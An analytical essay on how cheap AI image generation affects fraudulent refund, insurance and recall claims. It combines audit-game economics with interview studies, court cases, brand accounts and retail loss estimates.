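Crocker and Morgan (1998), in *Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, modeled falsified insurance claims, assuming that the insurer can see whether a loss occurred but not how large it was. This assumption fits a driver who photographs a real dent and edits the photo to make the damage look worse. When such editing costs almost nothing, confirming that the accident happened no longer protects the insurer against an inflated claim.

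In *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, Crocker and Tennyson (2002) modeled liability claims for which audits can't deter exaggeration. The insurer does best to pay only part of each additional dollar claimed, though the cost of being sued limits how much it can underpay. In an earlier version, Crocker and Tennyson (1999) found that settlements of motor injury claims were consistent with this, with the largest underpayments on the losses that are easiest to exaggerate. If generators make it easy to exaggerate most losses documented by photographs, the model implies that insurers will underpay more kinds of claim. Small claimants would have little protection, because few people would sue over $40.

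Claimants may also be able to make checks more expensive. In *Hardball and the soft touch*, Bond and Crocker (1997) studied policyholders who put effort into evading verification, which raises the insurer's cost of checking. The best contract overpays losses that are easy to monitor, which reduces the incentive to evade.

Generative tools could raise the checking cost, k, as well as lower the forging cost, c. Suppose an employee used to spot crude forgeries by looking at the picture for a minute, at a cost of 50 cents. The false share for a $20 claim would have settled at 2.5%. If the only reliable check is now a $15 return, it settles at 75%. In the inspection game, forgeries that are harder to detect therefore raise the false share more than forgeries that are only cheaper to make.

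### The difficulty of promising to check

A payer could do better by announcing a checking rate and sticking to it. If claims are $150, the penalty is $100, and forging a claim costs 20 cents, a rate just above 60% would deter everyone. Checking that share of the 900 honest claims costs about $8,100, compared with a total of $15,000 when the payer and the forgers react to each other. Committing to a rate would make even very small claims worth checking. A shop that checked about 9% of its $10 claims would make forging unprofitable at an average cost of $1.34 per claim, although each check costs more than the claim itself. With no penalty, the shop would have to check 98% of them, at an average cost of $14.70 per claim.

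Once nobody forges, every check finds an honest customer, and a manager looking to save money will stop checking. Forgers can foresee this. Picard (1996), in *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud*, examined a market in which insurers cannot tell honest policyholders from opportunists. If insurers can't credibly commit to their audits, honest policyholders lose, and the loss can be large enough to shut the market down. Cheap generative tools make this worse by turning people who lacked the skill to cheat into potential opportunists. In the equivalent of a market shutdown for refunds, payers would stop giving refunds on a photograph alone, even to customers who have never lied.

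Picard proposed transferring the cost of monitoring to an agency that insurers fund jointly. If the agency paid $10 of each $15 check, a payer would check whenever πv exceeded $5, and the false share for $150 claims would settle at 3.3% instead of 10%. Bourgeon and Picard mention other partial remedies, such as an independent investigator or a reputation for tough audits. A marketplace that handles millions of claims could build such a reputation more easily than a shop that handles a few dozen.

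Bourgeon and Picard study a less attractive solution. When an insurer audits an honest claim, it often finds a clause that lets it pay less. They give the example of a traveller who took a taxi to Gatwick airport, was delayed by traffic and bad weather, and missed a flight to Luxor. The insurer refused to pay for the lost holiday, worth nearly £3,000, because the policy covered delays only on scheduled public transport.

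Such nitpicking lets the insurer recover money from audits even when the claimant is honest. If audits cut honest $150 claims by an average of 5%, auditing becomes worthwhile when about 5.3% of claims are false, instead of 10%. If the average cut reaches 10%, or $15, audits pay for themselves without any fraud, and false claims disappear. An insurer that could commit to its audits would instead pay honest claimants a bonus after an audit. Honest claimants may therefore lose money to petty deductions because the insurer cannot make that commitment.

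### Checking only suspicious claims

Payers usually investigate the claims with the most warning signs, often called red flags, rather than a random selection. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) combines audit theory with this practice, using motor theft and collision claims from a large European insurer.

The average claim cost the insurer €1,284, an investigation cost €280, and the insurer estimated that 8% of claims involved fraud. Investigating an average claim would therefore cost €280 to save about €103. For a claim of that size, an investigation pays for itself only when the chance of fraud is at least 22%. Dionne and colleagues used 1,802 files to identify 13 red flags, such as a delay in filing or pressure for a quick settlement. They ranked all 8,192 combinations of these flags by how much more often each appeared in false claims than in honest ones.

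The best strategy was to investigate 9.23% of files. These would include 67% of the false claims and 4% of the honest ones, and about 58% of investigations would find fraud. On roughly 500,000 claims, this would save €21 million of the €51 million that fraud cost the insurer, but it would also send around 19,500 honest claims to the investigators. The estimates include suspected fraud, so some of the claims counted as false may have been honest.

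Dionne and colleagues argue that payers should also make some checks that lose money, because the prospect of an investigation deters others from cheating. They therefore advise against running an investigation unit as a profit centre. An investigator who earns the same bonus for every fraudster caught will neglect the groups in which fraud is harder to find.

Scoring lets payers check some claims that are too small to check at random, but it helps less as claims get smaller. Suppose 5% of claims are false. To justify a $15 check on a $150 claim, a red flag must be about twice as common among false claims as among honest ones. For a $20 claim, it must be 57 times as common.

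Near-zero forging costs also weaken some red flags. Falsified documents or duplicated bills were the third strongest sign of fraud in the European data, after alerts from an expert and from outside organisations. A text generator can write a new receipt for each claim, so forgers no longer need to reuse an old one. Dionne and colleagues extended their model to fraudsters who can avoid triggering a red flag. In the simplest version, a flag stays useful as long as it is more common among false claims than honest ones. If a sign normally appears in 20% of false claims and 2% of honest ones, it still helps somewhat until 90% of fraudsters learn to avoid it.

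A generator can't hide that the claimant bought the policy shortly before the loss or has had an unusual number of accidents. Payers should therefore focus less on the picture and more on the claimant. In a study by Dionne and colleagues, policyholders who had only third-party cover made false claims more often, and the model selected 15.8% of their files for investigation, against 6.4% for policyholders who had damage cover and a car that matched their income. An honest driver in the first group would be more likely to be investigated because similar customers made more false claims.

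### Where the assumptions fail

Townsend, Bourgeon and Picard, and Dionne and colleagues all assume that a check reveals the truth, but real checks make mistakes. If a check catches only 70% of forgeries, the share of $150 claims that are false settles at 14% instead of 10%, and payers must check 86% of these claims to deter forgery at 20 cents a picture. If a check catches less than 60%, forging pays even when the payer checks every claim. When pictures cost $20, catching just over 52% was enough to deter it. If forgers face no penalty because they have nothing to lose, the minimum catch rate rises from 87% at $20 a picture to 99.9% at 20 cents.

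Checks can also lead payers to reject honest claims. In the short run this has the same effect as nitpicking, since a payer that wrongly refuses a $150 claim keeps $150. Unless the customer complains or leaves, the payer has little incentive to correct the error.

The inspection game also assumes that forgers know the checking rate and respond rationally to it. Most people don't know it, and Feess, Nguyen and Noy (2025) note that insurers generally say little about how they detect fraud or what they find. Dionne and colleagues show that their conclusions still hold if people have only rough beliefs and revise them after hearing what happened to other people's claims, as long as those beliefs follow the actual checking rate. If a video tells thousands of viewers that a shop never checks claims below $50, false claims will rise quickly, but news that the shop has started checking may take much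 longer to spread.

Some evidence suggests that claimants respond to financial incentives. Lammers and Schiller (2010) cite a study of Canadian car insurance by Dionne and Gagné, in which theft was more likely near the end of a two-year period of generous replacement cover. But they point out that standard models assume selfish, amoral claimants who consider only expected gains and penalties.

That is the least realistic assumption, since many people would not cheat however much they stood to gain. *Moral, social, and economic dimensions of insurance claims fraud*, a review article, reports that most research finds opportunistic fraud more prevalent than planned criminal fraud, and treats consumers' ethics and attitudes as an important part of the problem. Dionne and colleagues account for this by giving each policyholder a different moral cost of cheating, which works like a higher forging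 cost in the inspection game. If the people on the verge of forging a $150 claim would need an extra $50 to do it, payers can deter them by checking 32% of claims when pictures cost $20, and 40% when pictures cost 20 cents. The increase is still about eight percentage points, but payers start from a much lower rate.

Checks may weaken people's scruples about fraud. Bourgeon and Picard cite research in which consumers excuse insurance fraud as a response to unfair behaviour by insurers. A payer that treats every claimant as a suspect because forgery has become easy could therefore lead some of them to commit fraud. Bourgeon and Picard allowed for nitpicking to weaken people's scruples and still found some nitpicking optimal.

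If most customers are honest, the false share of small claims may stay far below the level at which payers start checking. Suppose image generators raise the false share of a shop's $20 claims from 1% to 5%. On 1,000 claims, its losses would rise from $200 to $1,000, but checking every claim would cost $15,000, so the shop would be right to keep paying without checks.

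## How forged refund claims work in practice

Chinese marketplaces come close to meeting the conditions under which false claims should multiply. Many refunds are small, platforms approve many of them without inspection, and merchants usually bear the cost. Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed account of refund fraud there. They interviewed 29 people who had handled it, 17 of whom had worked for merchants and 13 for platforms, with one person counted in both groups.

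The merchants sold goods such as fruit, toys and furniture, mostly on the marketplaces Taobao, Pinduoduo and Douyin. Most of the platform staff worked in customer service or after-sales. The online interviews lasted 48 minutes on average and covered recent disputes, how participants had judged the evidence, and what had kept them from acting on their suspicions. Two of the researchers then grouped the answers into themes.

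This design can show how refund fraud works but not how common it is, because Zhang and colleagues recruited people who had already dealt with it and measured nothing themselves. They also spoke to no fraudsters. They acknowledge that merchants may misremember cases and may never notice some forgeries. A merchant who has lost money to a few fakes may also mistake an honest customer's odd-looking photograph for a forgery.

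### Fraud at four stages of an order

Zhang and colleagues sorted the reports by the stage of the order at which the fraud happens.

| Stage | What interviewees described | Role of generative tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before shipment | Organised groups order through many accounts to collect discounts and shipping subsidies | Inventing buyers who look genuine |
| Dispute | Buyers report damage that never happened, or say the merchant agreed to a refund | Making the pictures and messages |
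| Return | Buyers obtain the refund before the merchant has inspected anything, then send back the wrong item or keep the goods | Making pictures that automated support accepts as proof of a fault |
| Communication | Buyers threaten bad reviews or complaints to regulators | Small, though some buyers threaten to publish forged pictures |

They list nine tactics and mark five as enabled or amplified by generative tools. The other four, which include abusing discounts and threatening complaints, work without a forged picture. Some buyers still damage goods by hand. Interviewees described ripped clothes, broken mirrors, and a necklace with one part broken and the rest reusable. Those buyers gave up some or all of the item's value to get their evidence, whereas a buyer with a forged picture keeps an undamaged product.

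A fruit seller reported that somebody had used one altered photograph to claim compensation from four shops at once. Reusing the picture saved the fraudster little, since making four would have cost almost nothing. Each shop saw only one complaint, so the shops could have discovered the reuse only by comparing complaints. Some merchants post suspicious pictures in chat groups. A Taobao worker said that staff notice identical flaws only when they summarise cases at the end. Ten of the 29 interviewees thought that privacy rules stood in the way of a fraud database shared between platforms.

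A seller of menswear and fresh produce said that more people now forge refund claims because anyone can type an instruction. That fits the prediction that cheap tools turn unskilled people into forgers, although merchants see only the claims and have to guess how skilled the claimants are. Merchants also noticed surges in false claims after big promotions. Lu's *China consumers use AI to alter product photos, claim refunds* reports that several shop owners received generated photographs of damaged goods around the Double 11 shopping festival in November 2025. Orders also surge at those times, so a rise in false claims does not necessarily mean that the false share has gone up.

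### Why merchants pay claims they don't believe

One after-sales worker at Taobao reported the 20 yuan (about $3) limit for near-automatic refunds without return, and called these refunds an "internal loss". If the platform does absorb them, merchants are not the only ones paying for its leniency. Practice varies between platforms. A worker at Dewu, another marketplace, thought that automated systems should generally not handle requests for a refund without return.

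Twelve of the 17 merchants said producing evidence against a claim cost them far more than making the claim cost the buyer. The fruit seller earned about one yuan of profit per order, too little to justify the labour of reporting even one customer to the market regulator. If a box sells for 30 yuan, one false refund wipes out the profit on 29 others, but an hour spent fighting it would probably cost at least as much. A toy seller films every shipment because the platform rejects a buyer's claim only on very strong evidence. Merchants who win a dispute still wait a long time for their money.

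The inspection game includes only the work of finding out whether a claim is true. These merchants often believe they already know, but they also have to do the work of convincing the platform. Xiao describes a porcelain seller, Wang Xinran, who recognised a forged picture of a broken item and then received verbal threats from the buyer. Wang asked the courier for a video of the packing, consulted the police and repeatedly contacted the platform's customer service. The shop listed no new products for several days.

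Eleven of the 17 merchants in the interviews also worried about their reputation. One said a bad review costs more than losing the sale of several garments, because a lower rating makes the shop harder to find. Another clothes seller hints to the buyer that the picture may be fake, but still pays some compensation. Platform staff have little reason to be stricter. One said nobody rewards them for stopping fraud, and another said slow responses cost them their bonus.

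A merchant who recognises a forgery but refunds the buyer anyway does nothing to deter the forger, so the rate at which merchants spot fakes overstates the forger's risk. The penalty for being caught is often small. One merchant described these buyers as gamblers who get a free product if the merchant is fooled and still have the item they bought if not. According to Xiao, a merchant who wants to block a malicious buyer must submit evidence and wait for the platform's review, and the buyer can keep ordering and complaining in the meantime.

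Some merchants test buyers they suspect by offering a return or an exchange, on the theory that a dishonest buyer only wants cash. The test is weak for cheap goods because an honest buyer may also refuse to pack up a broken mug and take it to a parcel shop.

### Goods that nobody sends back

Interviewees said that fraudsters chose expensive or perishable products, though they also mentioned snapped phone cases. A Pinduoduo worker gave the example of durians, tropical fruits that cost far more than a phone case, with mould added to the picture. If cheap forgery mainly made small claims worthwhile, the interviewees should have described mostly cheap goods.

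Asia Business Daily's *Anyone Can Tell These Photos Are Strange* reports that the disputed products in China often cost less than 100 yuan (about $14). Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, told China Daily (2025) that he thinks the fraud mainly targets fresh produce and other food, and described it as rare for now.

These accounts are consistent if whether the buyer must return the item matters more than its price. A payer waives the return of a phone case because postage would cost too much, and of a durian because the fruit would rot. Merchants also have more difficulty disputing claims about fruit. The fruit seller explained that a clothes shop can film a product before sending it, but fresh food changes during transport, so a film of a perfect durian proves little about its condition on arrival. In the model, checking a perishable item is expensive or impossible whatever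 its value, and a forger who can choose between two unchecked products will choose the higher-priced one.

The interviews probably overstate the share of expensive goods, because people remember a lost durian better than a lost phone case. Nobody examines refunds that the platform approves automatically, so none of the interviewees could have known how many of those were false. The theory predicts the largest increase among the smallest claims, which the interviews tell us least about.

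### Claims that ended with the police

The best-documented Chinese case concerns durians. In January 2026 an e-commerce platform reported a man surnamed Tan, from Hengshan county in Hunan, to the police. According to *4个月下百余单，男子伪造水果腐烂恶意申请“仅退款”被判刑* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, Tan ordered expensive fruit, used AI software to make it look rotten or mouldy in photographs, and claimed refunds without returning it. He then sold the fruit cheaply to friends and through second-hand listings. Police seized 75 phones at his home.

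The court found that Tan had placed more than 100 orders in four months and obtained 60 durians and five boxes of cherries, worth just over 16,000 yuan (about $2,300). That averages about 160 yuan ($23) per order, or about 246 yuan ($35) per item received. The number of successful claims isn't certain, because Xiao describes more than 100 malicious refunds while the broadcaster's report counts orders. If every durian and every box of cherries was a separate order, more than a third of the orders brought Tan nothing.

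Both averages are many times the 20 yuan that the Taobao worker mentioned. Tan filed many small claims, as the model predicts for someone with replaceable accounts, but he targeted the most valuable goods that sellers would not ask him to return. He collected fruit worth about 4,000 yuan a month and resold it for less, so the business was not lucrative.

Tan confessed and gave back everything he had gained. The judge said these facts alone would have meant six to nine months in prison, possibly suspended. But Tan had a 2024 fraud conviction, so the court sentenced him to a year and fined him 5,000 yuan.

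The fruit sellers could hardly have brought this case themselves, because each had only a minor dispute over spoiled fruit. Only the platform could see that more than 100 orders formed a pattern. The case also affected other residents of Hengshan. Several platforms listed the county as a high-risk area, and sellers refused to send durians or cherries there. A police officer said that nobody in Hengshan could buy them online at the time.

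In November 2025 a shop owner from Suzhou surnamed Gao sent a customer eight live crabs. The customer claimed that six had died and sent pictures and video, and Gao paid 195 yuan (about $28) in compensation. China Daily reports that Gao then noticed that the numbers of male and female crabs differed between the pictures and the video, and shared these doubts online. Police found that the customer had faked the video with AI. They recovered the money and detained the customer for eight days, an administrative penalty that Chinese police can impose without a criminal trial.

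Eight days in detention is a severe penalty for a $28 refund claim. A buyer who would pay 2,000 yuan to avoid detention could not expect to profit from such a claim if the police caught more than about 9% of the people who tried. But the police got involved only after Gao published the story, so most buyers probably don't see detention as a realistic risk.

The other sellers in China Daily's article had less success. A citrus shop in Zhejiang province received several claims over three months, with pictures of rotten, shrivelled or infested fruit. The owner, who films every parcel before sending it, at first blamed the courier. The owner's daughter then found what looked like traces of a watermark on one picture, but the platform rejected the family's complaint for lack of evidence and told them to negotiate with buyers who had already blocked them. The orders totalled less than 1,000 yuan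 (about $142), too little to open a criminal fraud case. In another dispute, over a 50-yuan plush toy, the platform sided with the buyer until the seller's story spread on social media.

A toy seller told Zhang and colleagues about recovering the same sum, 50 yuan, after media attention, so the two accounts may describe a single dispute. Because so few cases are documented, the number of articles about this fraud is a poor guide to how often it occurs.

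### What American brands have seen

The American examples are mostly failed attempts. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026) reports that a customer of the bedding company Boll & Branch claimed a set of sheets had arrived torn. The chief executive, Scott Tannen, thought the rip didn't look like torn cotton, and one picture carried an AI watermark. Staff asked the customer to show them the damage on a video call, but the customer never replied. A review of other recent complaints found a handful of similar images. Most of those claims had stalled when staff asked for more evidence, but Tannen admitted that some had probably succeeded.

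At Bogg, which makes moulded plastic bags, a customer complained about twisted straps, a real but harmless problem, and the company sent instructions for fixing it. The customer then reported a rip and resent the earlier photograph with damage added. Bogg sees such cases a couple of times a month.

Order Protection, which insures parcels for online shops, received a claim for trainers worth more than $600 that had supposedly arrived scuffed and stained. When staff asked for a video, the customer said there had been glass in the box and the shoes were already in the bin. In November 2026, the owner of a Los Angeles pizzeria caught a customer who had used a generated picture of a burnt pizza to ask for a full refund (Song, 2026, *AI Refund Scam*).

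Private sellers also receive such claims. TVP World reports that a growing number of Polish users of Vinted, a second-hand clothes marketplace, describe disputes over suspicious pictures and items that buyers never return.

Merchants can describe only the forgeries they noticed, which tend to be the clumsy ones. They also look harder at expensive claims, such as one for a $489 Boll & Branch duvet set. These accounts therefore show that customers attempt this fraud with ordinary consumer tools, but they give little evidence of how many succeed or what happens with cheaper goods.

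In March 2026, forged pictures were still less popular than an older scheme in which fraudsters falsify the tracking of a return, according to fraud specialists who spoke to Modern Retail. The specialists also reported invented shipping receipts, forged police reports for supposedly missing parcels, and floods of angry chatbot-written messages meant to wear down customer service staff. Forged documents pose the same problem as fake photographs for a company that relies on documents.

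### Growth figures from companies that sell protection

Companies that sell fraud prevention describe much faster growth than the brands do. Jordan Shamir, the head of Yofi, told Modern Retail that the problem had "exploded overnight", from isolated cases to daily ones across its merchants. Yofi works with thousands of brands, and Shamir could have meant one case a day among all of them or one a day at each. One case a day among 1,000 brands would be about one per brand every three years, while one a day at each brand would be far worse than the situation at Bogg.

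The most widely repeated figures come from Forter, which screens transactions for online retailers. Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* reports Forter's finding that returns abuse rose by 15% in six months, or 32% a year at that rate. The article attributes the increase to altered pictures, but doesn't give a starting number, list the retailers or give a method for separating forged claims from other abuse. Returns abuse also includes wearing clothes and then returning them, which 53% of merchants report in Forter's data, according to Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026).

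Retail Gazette also repeats Forter's statement that AI-generated damage claims are the fastest-growing form of return abuse. That could be true even if such claims are rare. If Bogg's two cases a month became six, the number would triple, but the cases would still take up very little of the company's time.

Forter's figure that more than 80% of fraud attacks on retailers now use AI is harder to interpret, because the article doesn't define "use". In a June 2025 post, Forter illustrated the effect of OpenAI's new image generator with a chart of fraud involving scripts and automation, in particular software that rapidly changes a fraudster's identity. Such software may well be spreading, but its growth doesn't show how many photographs are forged.

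Another fraud-prevention company, Ravelin, surveyed more than 1,500 merchants in ten countries. Africa Business' *Driven by AI, customers now rival criminals for ecommerce fraud, say merchants* (2026) reports that 64% had experienced AI-enabled fraud or abuse in the past year and that 43% had seen more fraud by their own customers. The 64% includes merchants who saw one suspicious picture as well as those who see them daily. Merchants' average losses to all kinds of fraud rose by 7.5%, so losses from any one kind could have grown rapidly only if they were small to begin with or if losses from other kinds fell.

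These companies benefit when retailers worry about fraud. They also see orders from many shops, which no individual brand does, so their figures may contain information nobody else has. Without definitions and counts, however, readers can't tell whether forged claims are common or still rare but rising steeply.

Accounts also differ on who commits the fraud. Forter's chief executive, Michael Reitblat, says many of the people behind false claims are shoppers who consider themselves savvy rather than criminal, and who sometimes boast about it on social media. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Modern Retail that a small percentage of fraudsters account for a huge majority of cases. Both could be right. For example, if 950 customers each file one false claim and 50 professionals each file 100, ordinary customers are 95% of the fraudsters, but professionals file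 84% of the false claims.

### Refunds for a fee

Customers can pay others to do the forging. Retail Gazette describes groups that sell "returns-as-a-service", helping shoppers obtain fraudulent refunds for a percentage of the proceeds. Modern Retail's sources said that people usually pay organised groups to carry out the scheme with falsified tracking. This trade is older than convincing image generators. In its 2025 post, Forter dated the rise of refund fraud to about five years earlier and partly blamed such services. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study of "Concession-Abuse-as-a-Service".

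A service like this makes smaller fraudulent claims profitable. Suppose it takes a quarter of the refund and charges nothing if the claim fails, so the customer has no forging cost. With the earlier assumptions of a 5% chance of detection and a $100 penalty, the customer profits on refunds above about $7, compared with $26 for someone who spends $20 on forging the evidence. Unskilled people with few scruples could therefore commit refund fraud before they had image generators.

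If each claim costs the service $10 in work, its quarter of the refund covers that only when the refund is above about $42, so it would turn down smaller claims. If generated pictures and messages cut the cost to $1, refunds of just over $4 become worthwhile. Where customers already pay someone else to cheat, cheaper forgery lets the service accept smaller claims.

The clearest reported example of small claims in bulk is a ring that Forter says it stopped from abusing the instant refunds of home and fashion retailers. According to Home of Direct Commerce, the group bought low-cost items, submitted altered pictures that showed them broken, and kept both the goods and the money. Forter puts the ring at $800,000. That would take 20,000 claims if the items averaged $40, but Forter has given neither the prices nor the number of claims. The Hengshan case, in which a court established the facts,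 involved goods worth about $2,300.

### Recalled products

Refund fraud normally requires an order, which limits how many claims one person can file, but product recalls remove that limit. When a manufacturer finds that a product is dangerous, it offers owners a refund, a repair or a replacement, and many owners bought the product in a shop that kept no record of their name. A fraudster with a forged receipt and a picture of the product can therefore claim for something they never bought.

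In April 2026 the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees recalls of products such as toys and household appliances, asked the public for information about recall fraud. It wanted advice on preventing fraud without making it harder for consumers to get a remedy, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Launches National Recall Fraud Effort* (2026). In the formal notice, CPSC (2026) warned that such fraud may also distort data on how well a recall is working.

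*When Recalls Go Rogue*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, summarises the 20 comments the agency received. Recall administrators and technology companies raised generative AI more often than any other subject. Sedgwick, which manages recalls for manufacturers, said that generated images had made photo checks unreliable. It gave an example of 20,000 suspected fraudulent claims with a potential cost of several million dollars, or at least $100 per claim. In the past, Sedgwick said, companies would have paid such claims and reported them to the regulator as genuine corrections.

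This is the largest count of suspected false claims in any of these accounts, but the claims are only suspected to be false, and Sedgwick sells the service of managing such claims. Truepic, another commenter, recommended photographs taken live in an app like the ones it makes. Some fraudsters also complain to the agency to pressure companies into paying doubtful claims, much as some Chinese buyers threaten to report merchants to regulators.

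Several commenters considered physical return the best protection. The Toy Association, an industry group, suggested that companies could ask for only the smallest critical part. A return also keeps the owner from reselling a dangerous product after collecting the refund. But individual commenters pointed out that requiring a return makes people do more work to fix a problem they did not cause. Fewer owners are likely to respond as a result, and those who ignore the recall may go on using the product.

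## What retail loss figures show

Two industry-wide American estimates put fraud at 9% and 2% of returns. Individual cases and growth rates from fraud-prevention companies don't show how much retailers lose to false refund claims overall, or whether the amount has risen since image generators became common.

### Why one estimate is 9% and the other 2%

The higher figure comes from the National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025). The federation and the returns company Happy Returns surveyed 358 people who work in online sales at American merchants with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They asked roughly what percentage of returns was fraudulent, excluding wardrobing (wearing something and then returning it) and bracketing (ordering several sizes or colours and intending to return some). Among merchants that track such incidents, the average answer was 9%. The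 federation projected returns of $849.9 billion for 2025, so 9% would be about $76 billion if fraudulent returns were worth as much on average as honest ones.

The lower figure is in Appriss Retail's *The 2026 Total Retail Loss Benchmark Report* (2026). Appriss Retail sells software that helps shops decide whether to accept a return. The company used client transactions covering 250 million customer identifiers, a survey of 1,020 consumers, and published industry figures. Where consumers' answers disagreed with the transactions, it relied on the transactions.

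| | NRF and Happy Returns | Appriss Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Returns in 2025 | $849.9 billion | $706 billion |
| Fraud | 9% of returns | 2% ($14 billion) |
| Abuse | No overall estimate | 12% ($86 billion) |
| Wardrobing and bracketing | Left out | Counted as abuse |
| Basis | Estimates by online sales staff | Clients' transactions, a consumer survey and industry figures |

Appriss Retail defines abuse as "excessive but legitimate returns", and fraud as fake receipts, the return of stolen goods and other behaviour with malicious intent. Together they make up 14.2% of returns, or about $100 billion. The different treatment of wardrobing explains why 14.2% is higher than 9%, but not why the two estimates of fraud alone differ so much.

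Part of the explanation is probably that the respondents to NRF's survey work in online sales. They ranked overstated quantities and decoys (a different item sent back in place of the original) as the most common types of fraud. Both work best when a parcel sits unopened in a warehouse for days. In Appriss Retail's data, 81% of returns by value happen in a shop, where an employee can look in the box. Only $131 billion of goods were both bought and returned online, and 9% of that is about $12 billion, which would fit within Appriss Retail's $14 billion. The survey question did not specify online returns, but these respondents may well have had them in mind.

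A manager's estimate can include suspected fraud that nobody proved, whereas transaction data mainly show repeated behaviour. A customer who makes one false claim in five years looks honest in the data, and someone who returns half of what they buy stands out, whether or not they have lied. Appriss Retail's clients may also differ from other retailers, because a shop with a returns problem has more reason to buy its software.

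Both sponsors sell a remedy for the problem their figures emphasise. Happy Returns runs drop-off points where staff check the item before the customer gets a refund, which guards well against decoys and empty boxes. Appriss Retail's software warns customers who return too much, and its press release led with the finding that abuse costs six times as much as fraud. These commercial interests may have influenced which behaviour each company chose to measure and what it called that behaviour, though they do not make either figure wrong.

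### A flat total with changing definitions

Before 2024, NRF and Appriss Retail contributed to a single estimate. NRF changed its method in 2023 to include Appriss Retail's data on customer returns, according to *Brick-Filled Boxes. Bogus Receipts. Retailers Battle Fraudulent Returns* (2024), the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Wall Street Journal article. The share of returns that NRF considered fraudulent more than doubled from 2020 to 2023. The new method may explain some of that rise, and most of the period came before Adobe added a generative tool to Photoshop in September 2023.

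| Year | Estimated loss | Share of returns | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Just over $100 billion | 13.7% | Fraudulent returns, according to NRF |
| 2024 | $103 billion | 15.1% | Returns that the customer knew did not qualify for a refund, according to Appriss Retail |
| 2025 | $100 billion | 14.2% | Fraud and abuse together, according to Appriss Retail |

The definition of return fraud changed most between 2024 and 2025. For 2024, Appriss Retail classed the entire 15.1% as fraud, including cases in which customers knowingly broke a shop's rules. For 2025, it classed most of a similar total as abuse and wrote that most abusers do not realise they are doing anything wrong. Most of the fall in reported fraud from 15.1% to 2% came from this new label, so comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that return fraud had almost disappeared in a year.

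The total value of returned goods is also uncertain. NRF's figure for 2025 is $144 billion higher than Appriss Retail's, a difference larger than the entire estimated loss from fraud and abuse. For 2024, NRF's figure was $890 billion and Appriss Retail's was $685 billion.

This series shows no rise like the 15% increase in returns abuse that Forter reported within six months. If fraud were moving toward small claims on a huge scale, the total should have grown unless other kinds of fraud shrank, but it fell by about $3 billion between 2024 and 2025. An increase of $3 billion would equal 75 million false claims of $40, more than one for every five Americans, and other fraud would have to fall by the same amount to hide it. The lack of growth is therefore some evidence against an enormous wave of forged claims, provided that the total includes them.

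A smaller increase in forged claims would be hard to see in total retail losses. Ten million forged claims of $40 would cost retailers $400 million. That would be a serious new problem for the shops involved, but it would raise a $100 billion total by 0.4%, and changing the definition of loss can move the total by far more.

Retailers may also have reduced other losses in the meantime, for example by charging for returns. An NRF (2026) press release on a separate study reports that shoplifting incidents fell by 12.4% in 2025 while external theft and fraud continued to rise. Some thieves may have moved from shoplifting to fraud, but the external theft and fraud category covers far more than refund claims.

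### Refunds that may not count as returns

A buyer can get a refund by sending a forged photograph of a cracked mug, without returning the mug. The shop might record the refund as a return, as goods damaged in transit or as a goodwill payment. In the last two cases, it would probably not be counted in estimates of return fraud.

Appriss Retail divides its $706 billion into goods bought and returned in a shop, goods bought online and returned in a shop, and goods bought and returned online. These add up to the full amount, so refunds without return are either counted in the last category or left out. The 2024 estimate may also leave them out. Appriss Retail attributed the $103 billion to fraudulent "returns and claims", but 15.1% of that year's returns already comes to slightly more than $103 billion, which leaves no visible amount for claims in which nothing came back.

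In NRF's *2024 Consumer Returns in the Retail Industry* (2024), 24% of large retailers said they let some online customers keep the product when refunding them. The share was 31% among department stores, warehouse clubs and mass merchants. NRF did not report the number or value of these refunds.

Forged photographs are also missing from the types of fraud that retailers can report. The 2025 survey ranked six types:

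- overstated quantities
- decoys
- price switching
- tampering with return labels
- empty boxes
- returns without proof of purchase

The 2024 NRF survey of 249 professionals covered eight types of fraud. One was counterfeit receipts, which a text or image generator can produce, but none involved pictures of damage. Between 54% and 59% of retailers said each type had become more common in the past year. Because the shares were so similar for everything from empty boxes to employee theft, the answers probably reflect a general sense that fraud is getting worse more than separate counts of each type. NRF published no overall fraud share that year, so the 9% for 2025 cannot be compared with an earlier figure from the same survey.

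A retailer that lost a lot of money to forged photographs in 2025 could have included the loss in the 9%, and readers would have no way to tell. The flat total and the 9% are therefore weak evidence about forged damage claims in either direction.

### What shoppers admit to

NRF and Happy Returns also surveyed 2,006 consumers who had returned at least one online purchase in the past year. Asked whether it is ever acceptable to bend the truth when making a return, 45% answered "sometimes". The share was 66% among Gen Z, whom NRF defines as those aged 18 to 30. These answers are opinions, although NRF's table presents them as something shoppers admit to doing. The survey covered what respondents had done in a separate question.

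| In the past year | All shoppers | Gen Z |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a decoy | 20% | 39% |
| Sent back fewer items than they said | 21% | 37% |
| Tampered with a return label or its tracking | 20% | 38% |
| Returned an empty box | 18% | 33% |
| Returned used items | 27% | 49% |

These shares are surprisingly high. It takes some knowledge to tamper with a label so that the tracking shows a delivery while the goods go elsewhere, and it is hard to believe that one online shopper in five did it within a year. People who rush through online surveys tend to tick boxes at random, which inflates the figures for rare behaviour. Others may have misunderstood the question and reported an honest mistake, such as forgetting to pack one of three shirts.

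Shoppers returned an average of 4.8 to 7.7 online purchases a year, depending on their generation, so 100 shoppers would make around 650 returns. As a rough estimate, if they did each of the first four practices they admitted to only once, and in a separate parcel each time, 79 of those returns would be fraudulent, or 12%. Even without repeats, that is higher than the merchants' 9%.

The survey offers no evidence of a recent jump. Among Gen Z shoppers, 50% said in 2024 that they had returned a worn item, and 49% said in 2025 that they had returned used items. In 2024, 41% said they had returned a different item from the one they indicated, and in 2025, 39% said they had returned a decoy. These comparisons are loose because the wording changed, and none of the questions was about forged pictures.

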